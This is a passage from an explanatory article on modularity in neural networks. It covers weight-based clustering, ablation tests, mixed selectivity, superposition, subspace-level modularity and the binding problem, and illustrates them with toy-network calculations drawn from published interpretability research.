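Dropout raised Q without much change in the number of groups, which was usually between two and six. The score must therefore have risen because the contrast between groups became sharper. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that the similarity is $s$ within each pair of the toy network and $r$ between units from different pairs. The division into pairs then scores

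$$Q = \frac{s}{s+2r} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, the score is about 0.17. If the units in each pair become near-copies of each other, so that $s$ rises to 0.9, the score rises to 0.32, even though there are still two groups representing colour and shape.

Copies are useful during training with dropout. If a later unit gets its information about redness only from unit 1, and the dropout rate is 50%, it loses that information half the time. With two copies, it loses the information a quarter of the time, and with five copies about 3% of the time. Lange and colleagues suggest this is probably why the near-copies exist. They don't regard the near-copies as modules in the ordinary sense.

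There is also an argument that redundancy produces real modularity. When a system's parts never fail, every part can come to rely on every other, and connections that blur the boundaries between parts do no harm as long as they improve performance. When parts fail at random, this reliance is risky. An ant colony constantly loses ants, so it needs workers that can take over each other's jobs. Parts that can replace each other can't depend on the exact state of everything around them, so pressure towards redundancy should also make parts more independent.

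The argument is plausible for systems that lose whole modules, but dropout removes single units, and copies of single units are enough to protect against that. Unit 1 can replace unit 2 in the toy network, but this doesn't make the colour pair independent of the shape pair. A later unit could also protect itself by drawing on more units from more groups, which would make the groups less separate. To support the argument, an experiment would have to ablate everything outside a group and show that dropout had made the group better at working alone, which a higher Q can't show.

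The evidence from the weights is also ambiguous. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) found that dropout also made networks easier to divide into groups with dense internal connections. Lange and colleagues point out that near-copies may explain this result as well.

### Dividing a network by its weights

Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph in which every unit is a node, including the inputs and outputs. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between two units, so the method needs no stimuli. Units in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network have no direct links, so a densely connected group has to span several layers.

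To score a division of the network into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network. $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths at each unit in the group, which counts internal links twice. A low n-cut means that most of the link strength is inside the groups. Dividing by volume also discourages trivial solutions that cut off one or two weakly connected units.

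If we pick one of the $k$ groups at random and then a link at one of its units, with stronger links more likely, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the link leads out of the group. In the toy network, each half of the ring has a volume of 8, and two links of strength 1 leave it. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5, so the probability is 0.25. Both values are the same whether the halves keep the colour units together or the units behind A together.

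A weakness of the measure is that a division based on weights can depend on how a network happens to scale its activations, even when the scaling doesn't change what the network computes. In the toy network, if we double the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and halve those from the hidden units to the outputs, A and B keep the same values for every picture. But the n-cut of the division into colour and shape falls to 0.2, and the n-cut of the division by output rises to 0.8. The opposite change in the weights would reverse the two numbers.

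A few very strong weights also make any network easier to divide, wherever those weights are. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, divided the shuffled networks in the same way, and checked whether the original had a lower n-cut. They looked for the best divisions using spectral clustering, a standard approximate method, usually with 12 groups.

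For fully connected networks trained on images of digits or clothes, the difference was reliable but small. In one test with ten groups, Filan and colleagues first pruned the networks by removing the weakest weights until 90% were gone. Without dropout, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 7.14, compared with 7.40 for their shuffled versions. This means that a link had a 71% probability of leading out of its group, compared with 74% in the shuffled versions. With dropout, the probabilities were 67% and 74%. All 20 of these networks had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffled versions, but about two thirds or more of the weight still crossed the boundaries. An earlier paper on such networks, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

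Results for other networks were mixed. In the 2020 paper, only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was easier to divide than all of its shuffled versions, and five were harder than all of theirs. Filan and colleagues found that convolutional networks, whose units apply the same small filter all over an image, were usually no easier to divide than their shuffled versions when trained on CIFAR-10, unless the training used both dropout and pruning. Large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably easier to divide than their shuffled versions.

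A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, criticised the reliance on pruning. The reviewer noted that pruning is not common practice, and suspected that removing weights makes a network easier to divide almost by definition. One of the researchers replied that expander graphs have very few links and are still very hard to divide. Comparing the networks with their shuffled versions also addresses the objection well, because both have the same number of weights.

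Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one dataset, the two digits always matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on unrelated digits had a lower n-cut relative to their shuffled versions, as expected, but not a lower n-cut in absolute terms. The result only partly supports the idea that dense connections reveal separate computations.

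### Testing densely connected groups

If a group of units has a function of its own, ablating it should do more harm than ablating random units, and its members should have something in common. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, called these properties importance and coherence. They grouped units either by weights or by correlations between activations, and compared each group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

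Importance was the drop in accuracy when they ablated the group. They ranked each group against its random sets and turned the rank into a percentile $p_i$, where a low value means that the group was unusually important. They then combined the $n$ groups in a network into one statistic:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

This averages 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets. For VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, it was 2.54 for groups based on the weights of the whole network. The logarithm gives the few most important groups a lot of influence, so Hod and colleagues also calculated an average effect on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference from random sets. VGG-16 scored 1.21. A smaller network of the same type, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 1.50 on the first statistic but only 0.68 on the second. It had more unusually important groups than chance would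 produce, but its typical group mattered less than a random set.

Among other tests of coherence, Hod and colleagues searched for an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible, since a single image should activate all the units strongly if they detect related features. Most groups based on weights or on activations did better than random sets on this test. They also checked whether ablating a group harmed some classes much more than others. On average, the gap between the most and least affected classes was smaller than for random sets in every network and with every way of grouping. The units in a group therefore seem to respond to shared features of the input without specialising in particular classes.

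Hod and colleagues report that groups based on weights and groups based on activations did about equally well overall. The CIFAR-10 network is a partial exception. On the single-image test, its activation-based groups scored 1.33 and 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its weight-based groups scored 0.87 and 1.01. This is unsurprising, because units with strongly correlated activations should be easier to activate with one image. Similar scores don't mean that the two kinds of group contain the same units, because each kind was compared with random sets and not with the other.

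The tests can't identify what a group does, and Hod and colleagues recommend them only for finding groups worth studying further. Their ablations test whether a group is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient.

### Sparse connections without separate functions

Some networks have branches, which are parallel sets of units with no connections between them over several layers. The Alignment Newsletter summarises work by Chelsea Voss and colleagues on what they called branch specialization. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has two branches in its first two layers. In the first layer, one branch tends to learn black-and-white filters for edges and stripes, while the other tends to learn detectors for broad areas of colour. The same split appeared when the researchers retrained the network, even on a different set of photographs. In one part of another network, all 30 units related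 to curves were in the same branch.

Voss and colleagues suggest that the branches reflect a structure that would exist anyway. Without branches, a network might learn much the same units, with weights close to 0 between the two sets. If so, weak connections would be a good sign of separate functions. But the branches in AlexNet have no connections at all between them in those layers, so they don't show how much specialisation would remain if there were a few connections.

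Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied this with a network that they could divide to any degree. Each half had 100 recurrent units and received an image of a different digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half could recognise its own digit and needed to send the other half only one bit of information, whether that digit was odd or even.

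Every unit had connections to all the units in its own half, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the halves existed. The share of connections inside the halves is then $1/(1+p)$, and the share expected by chance is 1/2, so the modularity score of the connections is

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

It is 0 when all the connections exist and approaches 0.5 as $p$ approaches 0. Lange and colleagues used the same type of score, but Béna and Goodman applied it to connections instead of similarities.

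Measuring whether each half specialised in its own digit was harder. When Béna and Goodman retrained the output weights of one half to identify a digit, that half did very well even if its recurrent weights were random, because its activations still contained so much of the original image. They therefore forced the information through a bottleneck of five units before the output. They also used a measure based on correlations between activations, and one based on which weights are most useful for identifying each digit.

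At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections exist, there was little or no specialisation on any measure. The bottleneck and correlation measures started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections exist. The weight-based measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4. Even 1% is 100 connections in each direction, far more than a task that requires one bit should need.

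The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used smaller halves of 25 units each and reached a similar conclusion. One of its measures is ablation, the loss of accuracy on each digit when one half is missing. Béna and Goodman rescaled each measure so that 0 means no link between a half and a digit and 1 means a perfect link, then took the difference between the two digits. For example, if a classifier can read a half's own digit from its activations with a rescaled accuracy of 0.9 and the other digit with 0.7, the specialisation is only 0.2. Even when Q was above 0.4, specialisation was weak on all three measures.

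Specialisation was also stronger when the halves had fewer units, and weaker when the two digits in the training images tended to be the same. It was weaker, too, when both halves received both digits. In that case, the halves specialised mainly when they were too small to recognise both digits themselves. This may be why branches alone don't reliably produce specialisation, since a part with enough capacity and the right inputs can do the whole task itself.

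The measures can also miss a division of labour. When each half had its own output, one half often made all the decisions and the other supplied context. The deciding half needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation even though the two halves had different roles. Béna and Goodman chose tiny two-part networks and simple tasks for control, not realism, so the results don't show how sparse the connections in a large network would have to be for its parts to specialise. But they do show that one can't infer separate functions from sparse connections alone, even in a task designed to make separate functions easy.

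Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single input. Each half started specialised in its own digit. With many connections between the halves, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange information. If the images were noisy, it kept falling as the exchange continued. The same group of units, with the same weights, can therefore be nearly independent of the rest of the network at one step and thoroughly mixed with it at the next.

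## Modules that do not line up with single units

Grouping units by their responses is difficult when single units respond to several unrelated things. A unit that is active for both red things and circles belongs equally to the colour module and the circle module. A network with many such units can still keep colour and shape apart by using combinations of units instead of separate units, even though it may seem to have no modules.

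### Mixed selectivity

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as a single cell's consistent response to several statistically independent variables. The variables must be independent because a unit that responds only to red will also be more active for circles if most of the red pictures show circles. Mixed selectivity is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. For example, a unit whose activity rises by 0.5 for red and by 0.5 for circles has linear mixed selectivity, while a unit that is active only for red circles has the nonlinear kind.

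The idea comes from neuroscience. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons that respond to combinations of aspects of a task. These neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in flexible behaviour. According to Tye and colleagues, neurons that respond to only one aspect are the exception in much of the cortex.

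### Two features in two mixed units

Suppose that the toy network has only two hidden units, and that both respond to colour and shape. Let $c$ be 1 for red pictures and 0 for blue ones, and let $s$ be 1 for circles and 0 for squares. The activations are

$$u_1 = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad u_2 = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If we plot the four pictures with $c$ on one axis and $s$ on the other, these formulas rotate the plot by 45 degrees.

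| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red square | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Blue circle | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit represents colour or shape alone, but rotating the plot back recovers both:

$$c = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are weighted sums, so a later unit can compute either of them in one step.

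Ablating single units gives a misleading picture of this network, because each ablation damages its ability to distinguish both colour and shape. With unit 1 set to 0, a red square and a blue circle produce the same activations, so later layers can't tell their colours or their shapes apart. With unit 2 set to 0, the same happens to a red circle and a blue square. We can remove colour and keep shape by computing $c$ and $s$, setting $c$ to 0, and converting back to $u_1$ and $u_2$. A red circle and a blue circle then both produce −0.71 and 0.71.

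Colour and shape each correspond to a direction in activation space. These directions and all their combinations form a subspace. We can extend the definition of a response-defined module to subspaces by requiring activity within the subspace, rather than in particular units, to depend on the same stimuli.

The modularity score of Lange and colleagues would not detect these modules. The two mixed units are uncorrelated over the four pictures. If each unit had a copy, the layer would split into two groups and score 0.5, the same as the original toy network, but neither group would represent colour or shape.

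There is often no reason to expect single units to be special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if no activation function acts on a list of activations, one can multiply the list by any invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse without changing what the model computes. An activation function that acts on each unit separately does make the units special. A ReLU unit, for example, can't output −0.71, so unit 1 would need a constant of 0.71 added to its sum. Such a function may make features more likely to line up with single units, but doesn't guarantee it.

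A rotation can undo only linear mixing. Tye and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons and two two-valued variables, whose combinations give four points in a three-dimensional plot. If the neurons have pure or linear mixed selectivity, the four points lie in a plane. If one neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, the points form a tetrahedron. The extra dimension lets a later neuron make new distinctions, but it also means that the nonlinear neuron carries more than a rotated copy of the two variables.

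### Superposition

The two mixed units represent two features in two dimensions, so the rotation mixed them without superposition. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so the features can't all have directions at right angles. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of units that respond to unrelated features, but not as the same thing.

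Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing toward the corners of a regular pentagon.

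Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If one feature in the pentagon has a strength of 1, a reading along its two neighbours' directions gives 0.31 instead of 0, and a reading along the other two gives −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31. Two features are harder to separate when they occur together, so superposition works best when features are rare.

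No invertible map can give five features separate coordinates in a two-dimensional space, but two abilities that each use many features could occupy separate subspaces of a larger space. Saha and colleagues therefore distinguish superposition (how features share dimensions) from modularity (whether one computation can survive the loss of another). The extent of superposition in real models is also uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

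### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues tested for modules in subspaces by looking for a matrix $M$ that transforms a layer's activations $h$ into three blocks:

$$z = Mh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{res}]$$

Block $z_A$ should carry what function A needs, and block $z_B$ should carry what function B needs. The residual block $z_{res}$ holds everything else. Restricting $M$ in different ways defines three levels of modularity.

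- At the unit level, $M$ can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of units.
- At the orthogonal level, $M$ can also rotate the activations, which preserves all distances and angles.
- At the linear level, $M$ can be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The blocks can then correspond to directions that aren't at right angles.

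Every reordering is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so the most restricted level that works indicates how the network arranges the two functions. The rotated toy network is modular at the orthogonal level but not at the unit level.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained $M$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$. One had to produce the right answers $y^A$ for task A from $z_A$ alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from $z_B$. The training minimised

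$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task}\big(f_A(z_A), y^A\big) + \mathcal{L}_{task}\big(f_B(z_B), y^B\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

where the last term keeps $M$ within its level. This objective ensures that each block contains enough information for its task, but not that the network uses it. Saha and colleagues therefore ran the network again, and at every time step they applied $M$, set one block to zero, and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

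They summarised the effects in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\ 0\Big)$$

Here $\Delta^{sel}$ is the loss of accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{col}$ is the collateral loss on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two targeted losses minus the larger of the two collateral losses, so one selective ablation can't make up for an unselective one.

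In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Their average accuracy was 87.2% on each. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the worse side effect (0.036) from the weaker intended effect (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28 for these averages. That is a strong result for a task with two possible answers, because a network reduced to guessing would lose only about 0.37 in accuracy.

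The separation appeared only at the linear level. Reordering and rotation gave values near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The subspaces also needed several dimensions. Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. A direction can therefore carry information about a variable even if the network hardly relies on that direction.

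### Results for networks with many tasks

The main test again used networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks, and focused on the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks. The networks described earlier used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and 74% of their units specialised in one of these two tasks. Only 30% did in a second set of networks that used tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

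| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, even ablating units separated the tasks well. In the tanh networks, ablating the most specialised units harmed other tasks as much as the intended ones, and searching for better units raised the index only to 0.08. But the orthogonal and linear maps separated the tasks clearly. So the absence of specialised clusters in earlier networks of this kind doesn't show that they lacked separable functions.

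The exact effect sizes call for some caution. The linear values are the best across all the subspace sizes and condition numbers that Saha and colleagues tried. During training, they also kept the version of $M$ that did best on a quick estimate of the dissociation. This favours a high index, although the final test used new trials. The softplus networks' lower value at the linear level must come from an imperfect search, since the linear maps include every orthogonal map.

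Although the two subspaces are separable, neither accounts for all of its task's performance. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual block lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so the residual contains or supports something that both tasks use.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also studied networks that others had trained. For vision, they repainted each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 training images. They trained $M$ to place images of the same scene close together in one subspace and images in the same style close together in the other. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style.

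They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours within each subspace. The style ratio $R_s$ is the average share of neighbours that match the image's style in the style subspace, divided by the same share in the content subspace. The content ratio $R_c$ is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means the intended subspace is no better than the other. The results for Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, were as follows.

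| Level | Style ratio $R_s$ | Content ratio $R_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear | 16.08 | 5.26 |

No division of the units separated content from style, but a rotation separated them moderately well and a general linear map separated them strongly. Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern. The exceptions were the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, where both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a general linear map.

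For language, the two subspaces were meant to capture syntax and meaning. Saha and colleagues tested whether each sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax subspace shared its grammatical template, and whether its nearest neighbours in the meaning subspace were paraphrases. For the single nearest neighbour in Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax subspace's relative advantage at finding sentences with the same template was 0.33 at the unit level, 0.85 at the orthogonal level and 0.94 at the linear level. The paper's main text gives these figures for GPT-2 XL, but they match the appendix's values for Pythia 410M. The result for syntax is more convincing than the one for meaning, because paraphrases often share words, while sentences with the same template usually don't.

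The vision and language results are based on retrieval, not ablation, although the abstract describes both pairs of functions as dissociating under ablation. Retrieval shows that a subspace contains accessible information about style or syntax, but not that removing the subspace would make the model lose that ability and keep the other. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

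### Could the transformation create the modules?

A general invertible map can stretch and skew activations in so many ways that a search over such maps might find two "modules" in any network. The separation would then come from the map rather than the network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this.

In the motion and colour networks, the average index was 0.26 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for random maps. Each learned map was compared with 100 random ones, which stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a random direction in 256 dimensions is unlikely to match anything in particular. A harder control was to train new maps after shuffling the correct answers, which let training search for a map as before but removed the real tasks. The average index for these maps was only 0.01. Shuffling the content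 and style labels for Swin-Base similarly brought the ratios down to about 1.

The most informative control used real tasks that overlap. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In the other, it made the plain comparison or one in which it also had to ignore irrelevant stimuli. Even with the best settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair, in softplus or tanh networks. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category.

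These controls make it unlikely that the maps produce spurious separations, but some of the maps were extreme. In the vision experiments, a few had condition numbers of around 10,000, meaning they stretched some directions 10,000 times as much as others. If two subspaces are nearly parallel, removing one can leave activations far outside the network's normal range, and damage from such activations isn't good evidence of a missing function. Most of the maps were much milder, and the separation did not depend on the extreme ones. Still, a dissociation at the orthogonal level is easier to interpret than one that requires heavy stretching.

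### When units represent single variables

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) explain why a simple linear network sometimes gives each variable its own units and sometimes mixes them. The network has more hidden units than variables, and these units must preserve every variable perfectly without using negative activations. The best code under these conditions minimises the average squared activation plus a penalty on the squared weights. This setup resembles both biological neurons, which can't fire at negative rates and use energy when they fire, and ReLU networks trained with a weight penalty.

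Suppose the variables are redness $x_1$ and roundness $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. A unit for redness outputs $x_1 + b_1$, a unit for roundness outputs $x_2 + b_2$, and a mixed unit outputs $x_1 + x_2 + b$. Each constant has to be just large enough to prevent negative activations. If the variables average 0 and are uncorrelated, everything else in the comparison cancels, and the mixed unit uses less energy than the two single-variable units when

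$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

The following set of eight pictures meets those assumptions.

| Redness | Roundness | Number of pictures | Mixed unit, with $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The single-variable units each need a constant of 1. The mixed unit also needs only 1, because no picture has both the lowest redness and the lowest roundness. Its average squared activation is 2.5, versus 3.5 for the two single-variable units combined. One mixed unit can't replace both, since it gives the same output for different pictures. But the best code can shift a small part of each variable's encoding into a mixed unit, which lowers the activity and at first hardly affects the weight penalty.

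If we add one picture whose redness and roundness are both −1, the mixed unit needs a constant of 2. Its average squared activation rises to 4.89, compared with 3.11 for the single-variable units, so this one picture is enough to remove the advantage of mixing.

The general condition also takes correlations into account. Let $\bar{x}_j$ be variable $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from 0 than its maximum. In the best code, every unit depends on at most one variable if and only if

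$$\Big(\min \sum_j w_j\bar{x}_j\Big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar{x}_j\bar{x}_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \big(w_j \min \bar{x}_j\big)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more variables. The minima are over the dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average over it. A simpler condition is sufficient: each pair of variables must occur in all four combinations of their extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues call such variables range independent. They can be strongly correlated, as long as the rare combinations occur at all. This differs from the effect of correlation on the modularity score, which can merge two groups of units even if each unit still represents a single variable.

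Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a ReLU network took an image with a single lit pixel and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units separated these two variables if they were independent. The units mixed the variables when the extreme combinations were removed from the training data, but not when combinations along the diagonal were removed. Adding correlations while keeping the full range had a smaller effect than removing the extreme combinations. Without the penalties and the ban on negative activations, the units did not separate the variables even when they were independent.

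The theory may explain why softplus and tanh networks differ. Softplus outputs are never negative, so mixing can require adding a constant that increases the penalty on activity, while tanh outputs can be negative and need no such constant. This explanation is uncertain because the training that Saha and colleagues describe has no penalty on activity.

The theory also has a narrower scope than superposition, because it assumes more units than variables. It explains why a network might mix variables even when it has enough units to represent them separately. A single rare picture had so much influence in the example because the theory assumes perfect recovery. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best code ignored very unlikely combinations.

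Some mixed selectivity may also be an artefact of which variables researchers measure. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track its distance and direction from three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent. Each unit represented only one object. But when they analysed the units using only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

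## Combining modules to recognise conjunctions

A unit that is active only for red circles needs information about both colour and shape. In the original toy network, units 1 and 2 output 1 for red pictures and units 3 and 4 output 1 for circles, so a single later unit can combine both kinds of information.

### "And" and "or" in one unit

The later unit adds up the four activations, subtracts 3, and applies a ReLU:

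$$\max(0,\ h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4-3)$$

| Stimulus | Sum of the four units | Output when subtracting 3 | Output when subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Red square | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 3 subtracted, only the red circle activates the unit, so it computes "red and round". With 1 subtracted, it computes "red or round". Only the bias differs between the two cases. The conjunction requires the ReLU, because in a plain weighted sum redness would add the same amount whether or not the picture was round.

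The "or" unit outputs 3 for the red circle and 1 for the other two pictures. If a later layer needs the same value for all three, it can subtract twice the output of the "and" unit. Subtracting three times that output instead gives "red or round, but not both".

Any constant that is at least 2 and less than 4 picks out the red circle, but the choice affects how much the conjunction depends on each unit. With a constant of 3, zero-ablating unit 2 lowers the sum for a red circle to 3, and the output falls to 0. With a constant of 2.5, the same ablation leaves an output of 0.5.

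Real activations aren't exactly 0 or 1, so the calculation has to tolerate some error. Suppose a later unit adds a reading for redness to a reading for roundness and subtracts 1. If each reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct 0 or 1, the output is at least $1-2\varepsilon$ for a red circle and at most $2\varepsilon$ for anything else. These ranges don't overlap if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

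Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this is the right kind of requirement for features that later layers must combine. A weaker and more common requirement is that some threshold separates red from non-red inputs. Suppose that both kinds of reading range from 0 to 0.4 when the feature is absent and from 0.6 to 5 when it is present. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases perfectly, but the modules still combine badly. The later unit outputs 4 for a vivid red square with readings of 5 and 0, but only 0.2 for a pale red circle with readings of 0.6 and 0.6. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some features that meet only the weaker requirement, no single hidden layer can make the conjunction separable by a threshold.

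### Local and factored codes

Combining modules saves units when there are many possible combinations but later layers use only a few of them. With ten colours and ten shapes, a local code has a dedicated unit for each of the 100 coloured shapes. A factored code has ten units for colours, ten for shapes, and one for each conjunction that later layers use. That makes 25 units for five conjunctions, but 120 for all 100, which is more than the local code has. A factored code can save more units as features are added. With ten sizes as well, a local code has 1,000 units, while a factored code has 30 plus one for each conjunction used.

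A factored code also makes it easier to generalise. To respond to anything red, a later unit needs only one weight, from the unit for red. With a local code it needs ten weights, one for each red shape. If the training images include no red stars, it won't learn the right weight for them.

Olah (2023) explains in *Distributed Representations* that a local code has advantages too. With a local code, a later unit can use a weighted sum to select black circles and white triangles while excluding black triangles and white circles. This is impossible with a factored code, because a black circle and a white triangle together contain the same features as a black triangle and a white circle. Any weighted sum therefore has the same total over both pairs and can't score both members of one pair higher than both members of the other.

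Olah also warns that a simple classifier could mislead researchers, because it could detect "red" in the local code by adding up the ten units for red shapes even though the network has no feature for red.

Olah took these examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, which arranged four codes on a scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the codes differ in two ways instead: whether features combine to represent an object (composition), and whether there are more features than units (superposition). For ten colours and ten shapes, the four types could look like this:

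| Code | How it represents a coloured shape | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One unit for each coloured shape | 100 |
| Compositional | One unit for the colour and one for the shape | 20 |
| Mixed | Two of five units for the colour and two of another five for the shape | 10 |
| Dense | An arbitrary on/off pattern for each coloured shape | 7 |

The dense code is the smallest, but its features are hard to use. Suppose two units represent a red circle as 00, a red square as 11, a blue circle as 10 and a blue square as 01. No later unit can select red by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of these two units. Both red patterns would have to give larger sums than both blue patterns, but the two red sums add up to the same total as the two blue sums.

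The mixed code keeps colour and shape separate but puts the colours in superposition with each other, and likewise the shapes. The toy formula still works. Adding the two colour units and the two shape units for a green square, then subtracting 3, gives 1 for a green square and 0 for any other single object. But there is less room for error, because another object can now share three of those four units. Two objects at once can cause a mistake even about colour. If units $a$ and $b$ together represent green, an object whose colour activates $a$ and $c$ next to one whose colour activates $b$ and $d$ will also switch on both $a$ and $b$.

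This is an example of what Olah calls competition between composition and superposition. Four on/off units have 16 possible states. Four features that can occur in any combination need all 16, so the units can't also represent a fifth. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same four units can represent 16 features. When only a few features occur together, many combinations are unused, so a network can use both strategies.

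### The binding problem

The toy calculation works for single objects but can fail when a scene contains several. Suppose each unit outputs 1 if its feature is anywhere in the scene. A red square switches on units 1 and 2, and a blue circle switches on units 3 and 4. Their outputs sum to 4, so the later unit wrongly detects a red circle.

A red square with a blue circle, a red circle with a blue square, and a red circle alone all produce the same four activations, so no later layer could distinguish them, whatever formula its units used. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene with several objects, and the toy network discards the information this requires.

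Crowded scenes make the problem worse. Suppose a scene has $n$ objects, each equally likely to be a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. The probability of a false "red circle" is the probability that the scene contains at least one red square and at least one blue circle:

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

This is 22% for two objects and 74% for five.

The usual remedy is to compute the conjunction separately at each position in the image. Let $h_i(p)$ be 1 if unit $i$'s feature is present at position $p$. The network computes

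$$\max_p\ \max\big(0,\ h_1(p)+h_2(p)+h_3(p)+h_4(p)-3\big)$$

The red square and the blue circle each give a sum of 2 at their own positions, so the output is correctly 0. The order of the steps matters because the first version detects red anywhere and a circle anywhere, while this one detects both in the same place. A convolutional network needs few weights to do this because it applies the same filter everywhere, but it has to keep separate activations for every position.

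Position reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Units in later layers usually respond to larger areas of the image, and when one area contains both the red square and the blue circle, a red circle is falsely detected again. Objects can also overlap, in which case position may not separate them.

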